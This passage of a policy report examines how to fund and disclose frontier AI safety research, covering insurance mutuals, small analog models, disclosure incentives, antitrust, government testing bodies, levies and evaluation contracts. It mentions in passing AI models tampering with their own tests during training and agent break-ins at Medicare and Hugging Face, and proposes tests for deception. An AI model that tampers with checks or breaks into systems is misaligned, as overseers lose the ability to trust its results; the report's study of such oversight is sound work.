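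The Paris call for AI safety and security asks for more disclosure. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, have agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks, provide early warnings and permit some independent testing. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

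### An insurer that the developers own

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to pay for shared research. Trout proposes a law that would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of liability cover for specific catastrophic risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They could not satisfy the law by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer so much cover, so the developers would have a strong reason to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers.

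A mutual would pay for accidents at any of its members, so it would gain from any method that made all of them safer. In the earlier example of a $10 million safety fix that none of four companies would develop alone, a mutual owned by all four would pay for it and save them $20 million. It could then require members to adopt the fix as a condition of cover, as some cyber insurers require customers to use more than a password to log in.

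If the developers couldn't agree to form a mutual, Trout would have the government force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly. He expects this to cost developers more and produce less safety research than a mutual would. His main precedent is nuclear power, where a specialised insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its prices to what it finds. He also notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, and cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses.

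AI would be much harder to insure than a power plant. Insurers have almost no past claims from which to estimate the risk, and a new model can change it within months. Insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, and most of that would go toward covering the risk rather than funding research. A mutual also stops paying at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to study how to prevent a $200 billion disaster if the same work wouldn't also prevent smaller ones.

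Under negligence law, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore reduce its payouts by keeping safety standards low, and may avoid research that would raise those standards. For this reason, Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

The insurer would do more to increase safety research than to make the findings public. Its members would share the findings, but universities and developers outside the mutual might never see them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that public research grants remain essential. An insurance law is a complicated way to fund research alone, so it would make sense mainly if a government also wanted developers to be able to pay victims.

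### Small copies of large models

Outsiders could produce more of the knowledge themselves if they had suitable models to study. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that every developer that releases a frontier model should release a small "analog" of it within one to three months, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then use distillation, which teaches a small model to imitate a larger one. Anyone could download the analog, a general description of the data, and enough information to repeat the distillation.

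An analog with 8 billion parameters would cost an estimated $92,759, including three years of hosting. That is under 0.02% of the projected cost of the leading training run in 2025. A model of that size would satisfy the rule for frontier models with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

The benefit depends on whether remedies found in the analog work in the original. In the steering-vector experiments described earlier, vectors transferred between models usually performed within 5% to 10% of those made for the larger model, across seven kinds of behaviour that included refusing requests and flattering users. In another test, a vector from one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reduced toxic language in a version about twice as large.

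All of these experiments used models much closer in size than the proposal would allow. The largest gap was between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the small model was 12.5% of the large one's size, while the proposal would limit an analog to 5%.

The proposal also overstates a study by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model. Upadhyay and colleagues write that this recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance on standard tests. Burns and colleagues reported performance close to that of GPT-3.5, an older model, on language tasks, and weaker results elsewhere. Their results are encouraging evidence that a strong model can learn from a weak one, but they don't show that safety findings transfer almost perfectly.

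Even a faithful analog would miss internal incidents and any behaviour that appears only in long tasks or at large scale. Nobody could recall an analog after its release, so the developer would first have to check that it didn't pass on dangerous abilities. In a sensible trial, two or three developers would release analogs, and outside researchers would submit their best remedies for testing on the frontier models. If few remedies worked, there would be no reason to make the releases compulsory.

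### When a duty to report discourages testing

A disclosure law can leave everyone knowing less, because a company that never runs a test has no result to report. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding it early saves the developer $10 million in repairs and lost customers. The test is worth $2 million on average, so the developer runs it.

Now suppose the law makes the developer publish any flaw it finds, and that the bad publicity and lawsuits cost $8 million. Finding the flaw is then worth only $2 million, and the test only $400,000 on average, so the developer skips it. The public loses the disclosure, and the flaw goes unrepaired too. In general, the developer tests only if

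p × (B − D) > c

where p is the chance of finding a flaw, B is the benefit of finding it early, D is the cost of disclosing it and c is the cost of the test.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem for ordinary products in a 2012 paper. For any given amount of information, compulsory disclosure was better for consumers. But companies gathered more information when they could keep bad results to themselves, and this could make voluntary disclosure better overall. The difference disappeared under strict liability, where the company had to pay for the harm whether or not it disclosed the risk.

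In some markets, customers push companies to test by treating silence as a bad sign. For example, a restaurant that hides its hygiene rating probably has a poor one. AI customers are less likely to treat silence this way because they rarely consider catastrophic risk.

The incentive not to look is probably weakest for tests that a developer needs before it can sell a model. California also makes large developers follow their published frameworks and justify any material change, so they can't drop promised tests without explanation. But they write those frameworks themselves, and a company that expects embarrassing results can promise less from the start. The incentive seems strongest for searches through old logs. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in after reviewing billions of agent runs. A rule whose deadline runs from the date of discovery puts no pressure on a company that doesn't look.

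One remedy is to require the tests. In the example, a penalty of just over $600,000 for skipping the test would be enough. The EU takes roughly this approach by making developers evaluate their most capable models. But a company can run a required test badly, for instance by giving the model too little time or poor tools, and then truthfully report that it found nothing. Regulators also have to keep the list of tests up to date, which is hard when a newer version of the same model can do much better within weeks.

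The government could instead reduce the cost of reporting. If protection from lawsuits and fines brought that cost below $5 million, the developer would run the test again. American aviation has used this approach since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency limited penalties for chemical companies that handed over safety studies they should already have reported, and received roughly 10,000 submissions.

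Protecting a company from punishment gives it less reason to prevent the harm and could leave victims without compensation. A narrower rule would stop courts and regulators from using a prompt report as evidence against the company, but let victims sue over the harm using other evidence. Confidential reporting also means the developer loses less by disclosing, but other companies and researchers learn less.

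Outside testers solve a different part of the problem, because the developer no longer decides alone whether to investigate. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. They could search logs and repeat tests that the company would rather avoid. However, few people have the skills, each extra person with deep access is a security risk, and a tester who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to challenge it.

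A payment of just over $600,000 towards the test would also restore the incentive to run it, even with the full cost of disclosure. A disclosure law and a small grant can therefore get the test both run and disclosed, which neither would do alone.

### Competition law and the companies left out

Companies that cooperate on safety may break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the case relies largely on public statements from 12 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

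Sharing an incident report differs from agreeing to slow down because it leaves each company free to compete as hard as before. Joint standards fall between the two. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" could raise competition concerns. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies need not wait for one. A 2015 law set a precedent by exempting companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats.

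A waiver could also protect the kind of agreement that competition law exists to prevent. In the 1960s, American carmakers used an agreement to share pollution research to hold back emissions controls. An AI waiver should therefore list the kinds of information that companies may exchange and let officials inspect the records. It should not cover prices, release dates or promises not to develop a safeguard.

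Public rules largely avoid this difficulty, since a company that obeys a disclosure law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Even the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Industry exchanges also leave some developers out. SAFA isn't expected to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers at first, though it might if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that its standards could become a barrier to new competitors. Meta may not want to join anyway, since Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products. The companies that publish no safety research, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, may have the most to learn, but they aren't in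 the founding group.

Kolt and colleagues would include independent experts, which would help governments interpret the reports, but the reports still wouldn't reach every small developer. A government could ask for more in return for a waiver. For example, it might require members to publish the lessons from each finding six months after exchanging it, unless publication would help an attacker. The companies would get legal certainty, and knowledge previously limited to members would become public at almost no cost to taxpayers.

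### Matching the measure to the problem

Disclosure rules and exchanges suit findings that a company already has. Getting new research done takes a requirement, an insurer, better access for outsiders, or funding.

| Measure | Effect on under-disclosure | Effect on under-production | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Releases summaries to everyone | May make it worse by discouraging tests | Developers choose much of what they test and redact |
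| Confidential reports to a regulator | Informs officials | Little | Rivals and researchers may learn nothing |
| Required tests | Helps only if results are released | Reduces it | Companies can do the minimum, and tests go out of date |
| Protection for prompt reports | Reduces it | Removes a reason not to test | Weakens the penalty for causing harm |
| Outside testers with deep access | Helps if they may publish | Reduces it | Few qualified people, and security risks |
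| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Reduces it among members | Little | Outsiders can't see the findings or judge their use |
| AI Safety Fund | Little | Reduces it slightly | Very small |
| SAFA | Could reduce it through incident rules | Could reduce it if it tests models | Not yet launched, and no government oversight |
| White House Accord | Little | May reduce it through audits | Voluntary, with no duty to publish |
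| Jointly owned insurer | Reduces it among members | Reduces it for insured risks | Difficult to price, and needs a new law |
| Analog models | Little | Lets outsiders do more research | Transfer is untested across the required gap in size |

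## Deciding what public money buys, and on what terms

When neither companies nor rules will supply a piece of safety knowledge, a funder still has to choose whom to pay. The funder gets something different from each of the main options.

| Form of support | What it buys | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside researchers | Independent work, usually published | Researchers rarely see saved copies of a model or a company's logs |
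| A government testing body | Repeated tests by staff who can handle secrets | Companies can refuse access, and officials can stop publication |
| Computing time and model access | Larger experiments and more thorough tests | The developer usually decides what the access includes |
| Tax relief | More spending that a company labels as research | The government can't choose the subject or require publication |
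| Direct payment to a developer | Findings from inside a training run | The company may have planned the work already |

### Grants to outside researchers

The UK's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. AISI opened it to applicants on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and set a deadline of 10 September. By the time it announced the first grants in February 2026, new backers had raised the total to over £27 million. More than 800 applications came in, and about 60 projects in eight countries won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. Roughly one in 13 applications succeeded, and the average grant was about £450,000.

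Part of this money comes from developers. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funders. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

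The grants can come with computing time, credits for using commercial models and advice from AISI's own researchers. But with credits, researchers can only use a finished model, much as a customer does. They can't examine the copies saved during training to find out when the model began tampering with its tests. The fund therefore suits theoretical work and experiments on small or open models better than research on what happened in a particular training run.

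Grants are also slow. The fund made its first awards almost seven months after its launch, while OpenAI took 16 days to release a model that matched Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network. A delay of almost seven months matters little for a mathematical question that may take years, but it rules out most work on a model that is training now.

The fund's future is also uncertain. In February the government promised a second round for that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. This uncertainty makes it hard for a university to hire people for a three-year project.

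US federal spending is harder to add up, because the budget doesn't list AI safety research separately. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* describes a fiscal 2026 bill that would give $8.8 billion to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science. The administration had asked for a 57% cut. In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards for safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and another donor, but those awards are three years old and a poor guide to what it spends today.

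### Government testers with unequal budgets

AISI received £240 million in the UK's 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the money is part of a £2 billion AI package covering 2026-27 to 2029-30. AISI would get about £60 million a year if the government spread the £240 million evenly over that period. In October 2026 the government added £120 million. If AISI spent that over three years, its annual budget would rise to about £100 million. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

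CAISSI, its American counterpart, gets $10 million a year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. It would pay for one $10 million set of evaluations like the one compared earlier with a subsidized training run. The budget hasn't changed in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would double it to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. In mid-November 2026, the fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, was still a Senate Appropriations Committee draft.

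With this money, the centre had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported. It had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and developers supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that it could measure the models' capabilities. It published only a small part of this work, including assessments of Chinese models and late-2024 tests of two American models, run jointly with AISI.

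Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, reports that White House officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out after the model's release in July, but in August members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

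AP reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. This is consistent with CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which reported in October that three senior officials would move there. The centre had no permanent director at the time. One director had lost the job within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

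Critics told AP that officials might now alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. AP also describes a more hopeful view, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither effect is certain, and AP doesn't identify any finding that officials have changed. The halt to publication is a more definite problem for a funder because it keeps the findings inside the government.

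AISI has more money and publishes more, but it still depends on others for access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, telling it that only certain US organisations could use the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

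The Americans had a reason for going first, since officials may want to fix any flaws a model can find in US government computers before anyone abroad gets the model. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). For a few weeks, though, AISI could not be sure of seeing the newest models, even with a budget several times larger than CAISI's. A government that wants reliable access has to secure it by law or contract, and for foreign companies it may also need an agreement with their governments.

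### Computing time, tax relief and direct payments

Some researchers have good questions but not enough computing power to answer them. Public computing time helps them train small models or examine the inner workings of open ones without a developer's permission. The UK plans a twentyfold expansion of the computing power it provides to researchers, although AI safety will be one of many uses.

Access to closed models usually comes from the developers. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the UK's new biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £165 million of public money for the same work, so the companies may be contributing more than the state in nominal value. But, as with Anthropic's credits for Mythos Preview, the credits probably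 cost the companies less than their nominal value. Credits also don't cover saved copies of a model, training logs or a version without safeguards unless the agreement includes them. A funder should therefore negotiate the kind of access before its cash value.

Tax relief is the simplest form of support to administer because the company chooses the research and claims the money back. Britain and the United States already have tax credits for research in general, and a higher rate for safety research would make more of it profitable. There is good evidence that such incentives can work. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that more generous relief for smaller British companies raised both their research spending and their patents.

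A tax credit would work less well for frontier developers, which are large and would do much of the research anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $112 million. The government gives up $22.4 million in tax for $12 million of extra research, and the company doesn't have to publish any of it. The government could cut the cost to $2.4 million by restricting the credit to spending above the previous year's level, but companies would still gain by moving ordinary product research into the safety budget.

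Companies relabel spending when it saves them tax. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied Chinese firms that could pay a lower tax rate if they reported enough research, and attributed about a quarter of the reported increase to relabelling. Other work would be especially easy to relabel as safety research, because a tax inspector would have to decide whether a project that makes a chatbot more reliable counts as safety.

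Paying developers directly makes sense when only they can do the work. For example, no outside laboratory can save copies of a model in the middle of someone else's training run. But the payment should be for specific findings, because investors already fund the runs and general support can easily end up funding a faster race among developers.

### Who should pay

Supporters of public funding argue that it is reasonable for taxpayers to share the cost of research that also helps other developers and people who will never buy the product.

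Their other argument is that a tester whose income depends on a developer has a reason not to upset it. Drug research offers some evidence of this. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Companies may sponsor trials of their more promising drugs, which could explain part of the difference. But the reviewers didn't think the usual measures of a study's quality accounted for the difference.

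Opponents reply that whoever creates a risk should pay to understand it. A chemical company must pay to test its own waste, and it would be odd for taxpayers to cover this cost for one of the richest industries in the world. If a developer can afford a $500 million training run but not $10 million of tests, it may be better if the run doesn't happen. A subsidy also makes a risky activity cheaper, although a small payment for tests would hardly affect a decision to spend $500 million.

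This argument, like the earlier concern about accountability, is weaker for research that helps the whole industry than for tests of a company's own product. A rule could require every company to do such research, but then each would pay for much the same work.

The companies can afford to contribute, and there is a decent case for making them. But a company that pays for research directly usually chooses the researchers too. The Alignment Project partly separates these roles. OpenAI contributes money, and AISI runs the grant competition. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, supported the project on the grounds that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". However, the contributions are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results can stop giving.

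### A levy on developers

A levy would make the contributions compulsory. Each frontier developer would pay a small charge into a fund. An independent body would spend the money on research and testing, and would decide whom to hire and what to study.

British gambling companies used to donate voluntarily to research and treatment, and critics complained that the money was unpredictable and gave the industry too much influence. Since April 2025, licensed operators have had to pay a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year and assigned a fifth of it to research, which a public research agency oversees. It is too early to tell whether the research has become more useful or more critical, but the scheme shows that a government can collect the money without letting the industry choose the projects.

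There is better evidence that testing can be more honest when the company being tested doesn't choose and pay the tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly selected group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

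The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be attributed to the central pool alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI evaluation, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. An AI fund would need to pay for repeat tests too, and developers would have to keep the version of the model that the first team tested.

Based on projections by Abecassis and colleagues, a 1% levy on the cost of frontier runs would raise $11 million in 2026, $28 million in 2027 and $66 million in 2028 from the leading run alone. The 2026 amount is slightly more than CAISSI's annual budget.

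Developers would try to reduce the levy, for example by counting part of a training run as general research. Basing the levy on revenue would be simpler, but a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for internal use would pay nothing. Foreign developers might escape either version. The fund could also depend on a growing industry for its income, which might make its managers reluctant to recommend anything that slows growth. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would reduce that pressure.

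A levy also raises money without securing access. An independent fund could hire excellent researchers, but a developer could still refuse to give them the saved copies they needed. The law that creates the levy would have to include a right of access, or the fund would have to buy access by contract.

### What the contract should require

The UK's competitions for carbon capture, which stores carbon dioxide from power plants underground, are a useful precedent for buying knowledge. The second competition, launched in 2012, offered up to £1 billion towards building a full-scale plant. Two projects, at Peterhead in Scotland and Drax in Yorkshire, were still competing when the government withdrew the money in November 2015, and neither went ahead. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost of this competition and an earlier failed one at £168 million.

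However, the government had already paid the companies to design the plants, and their contracts required them to hand over reports called key knowledge deliverables. The government published these reports, which cover subjects including engineering, costs, risks and lessons from the projects, and engineers can still download them. Nobody built the plants, so the reports contain nothing about how they performed, and this was an expensive way to buy design studies. But the public would have got much less if the companies had owed their reports only after finishing a plant.

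A contract for AI safety findings should specify, before the work starts, the question each finding should answer, the test, the versions of the model and the amount of computing power. "Research on deception" is too vague, because a company could satisfy it with whatever it was already planning to write. The developer should earn the same amount whether a test finds a dangerous flaw or nothing.

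The contract should also set a publication date that applies even if the company cancels the model or changes its priorities. Six months after training ends might be reasonable. That leaves time to write up the results and fix urgent problems, and other developers may still be able to use the findings in their next runs.

Some redaction is unavoidable, and the contract can adopt the earlier rules for withholding dangerous findings. The developer should also be able to remove personal information and commercial secrets if readers can understand the finding without them. A reviewer with the full text should settle disputes within a fixed time. If even the bare fact is too dangerous to publish, the developer can satisfy the contract by reporting it in confidence to a government body named in advance.

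Outside testers need the right to publish unfavourable results. METR, one of the organisations that studied the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment protects it from one kind of pressure, but companies can also restrict what it publishes. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information about the model on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it didn't apply to the other reports on its website.

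That was a trade-off between deeper access and freedom to publish, and METR was open about it. A public contract should secure both. The developer could have 30 days to check a draft for secrets and factual errors, and could publish a reply, but it should have no power to approve the conclusions. The contract also has to cover the scope of the work, because the right to publish doesn't help much if the developer decides which events the testers can study. OpenAI, for example, asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

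Payment should follow delivery. AISI already does this with the smaller grants of its Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, researchers normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, though AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. A frontier developer can wait for its money more easily than a university can, so it shouldn't need an advance. AISI also asks for research that would not happen without the grant, which is a sensible condition to copy.

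It is harder to set what a developer should owe if it defaults. Suppose a developer is paid $7 million to run a set of tests, and the tests find a flaw that would cost it $15 million in lost business if made public. The developer would rather repay the $7 million than publish. The contract therefore needs either additional damages of just over $8 million or an outside team that holds the results and can publish them itself. The outside team is the better option, because a government may hesitate to sue a company whose cooperation it needs.

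Strict publication terms could put developers off. If the tests have a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that would cost the developer $15 million once published, agreeing to publish costs it $3 million on average. The developer may still sign, because it would learn about the flaw early enough to repair it, or it may ask for a fee on top of its costs. If it refuses any reasonable fee, the government will need to require the tests by law.

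### A $10 million programme attached to a training run

In a hypothetical programme, a developer is about to start a $500 million training run, and the government offers to pay for $10 million of extra evaluations. The developer agrees to do its part at cost because the results will be useful to it too.

| What the government buys | Price | Who receives the money | Due after training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
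| Twelve copies of the model saved during training, kept securely for two years | $1.5M | Developer | Immediately |
| Tests of all 12 copies for deception and for tampering with checks | $3.5M | Developer | 3 months |
| Repeat tests on four copies that the testers choose | $2.5M | Outside team | 5 months |
| A record of near misses during training and internal use | $1M | Developer | 3 months |
| A trial, in the full-size model, of three remedies that worked in small models | $1M | Developer | 5 months |
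| An audit of the whole programme | $0.5M | Independent auditor | 12 months |

The developer receives $7 million in total. The government pays the outside team and the auditor directly, so neither depends on the developer for its fee. All findings except agreed redactions become public within six months of the end of training.

The programme does not pay for anything the developer already has to do by law. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. The programme therefore pays only for a record of near misses. It also does not pay for the tests the developer needs before it can sell the model.

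Before the run, the developer deposits its existing test plan and budget with the auditor, who can later compare them with what happened. If the plan already included a final round of tests and a few saved copies, together worth $4 million of the programme, the other 60% is new. The developer could understate its plan, so the auditor should also look at what it did on its previous run without public money.

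The auditor then checks whether the tests could have found a problem. If all 12 copies pass, the model may be well behaved or the tests may be poor. The outside team therefore gives the testers another copy in which it has planted a known bad behaviour, without telling them which copy it is. If the testers miss the behaviour, their clean results for the other copies are weak evidence that the model is well behaved, and the developer has to repeat the tests before it gets paid.

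A year after training, the auditor asks other developers, AISI and academic researchers what they did with the findings. Useful answers would describe specific actions, such as another company running the same test and finding the same fault, or dropping a training method that had encouraged tampering. A long list of citations would be weaker evidence. A lack of response wouldn't prove that the findings were useless, since a rival might not want to admit that it had the same problem.

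The auditor can combine these checks in the calculation used earlier for evaluations:

net result = share of the work that was new × (0.7 × value to outsiders − $10M) − $3M

As before, the 0.7 allows for developers speeding up, and the $3 million is the cost of the tax. The value to outsiders is always a judgement, so the auditor should give a range and explain it. The table uses single figures to keep the comparison simple.

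| What the auditor finds | Share that was new | Value to outsiders | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer published everything, and the findings were as useful as expected | 60% | $40M | +$7.8M |
| The tests exposed a serious fault, which other developers then found in their own models | 60% | $60M | +$16.2M |
| The developer published everything, but had already planned nearly all of it | 10% | $40M | −$1.2M |
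| Redactions removed half of the value | 60% | $20M | −$0.6M |
| The developer published nothing | 60% | $0 | −$9M |

The outcome in the second row is the best for the public, though it would probably bring the worst headlines for the developer and perhaps for the minister who approved the payment. The third row would look like a success to anyone who counted only reports delivered on time. In the fourth, the developer did all the work, but the programme loses money because the findings are worth less to outsiders than the $21.4 million needed to justify the cost.

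If the developer published nothing, the government would recover its $7 million. Saving the tax cost on that $7 million would reduce the loss from $9 million to $6.9 million, but the effort spent on the tests would still be wasted. The auditor should then find out who still has the results. If the outside team has repeated the tests on its four copies and kept the right to publish, at least a third of the saved copies will have a public record.
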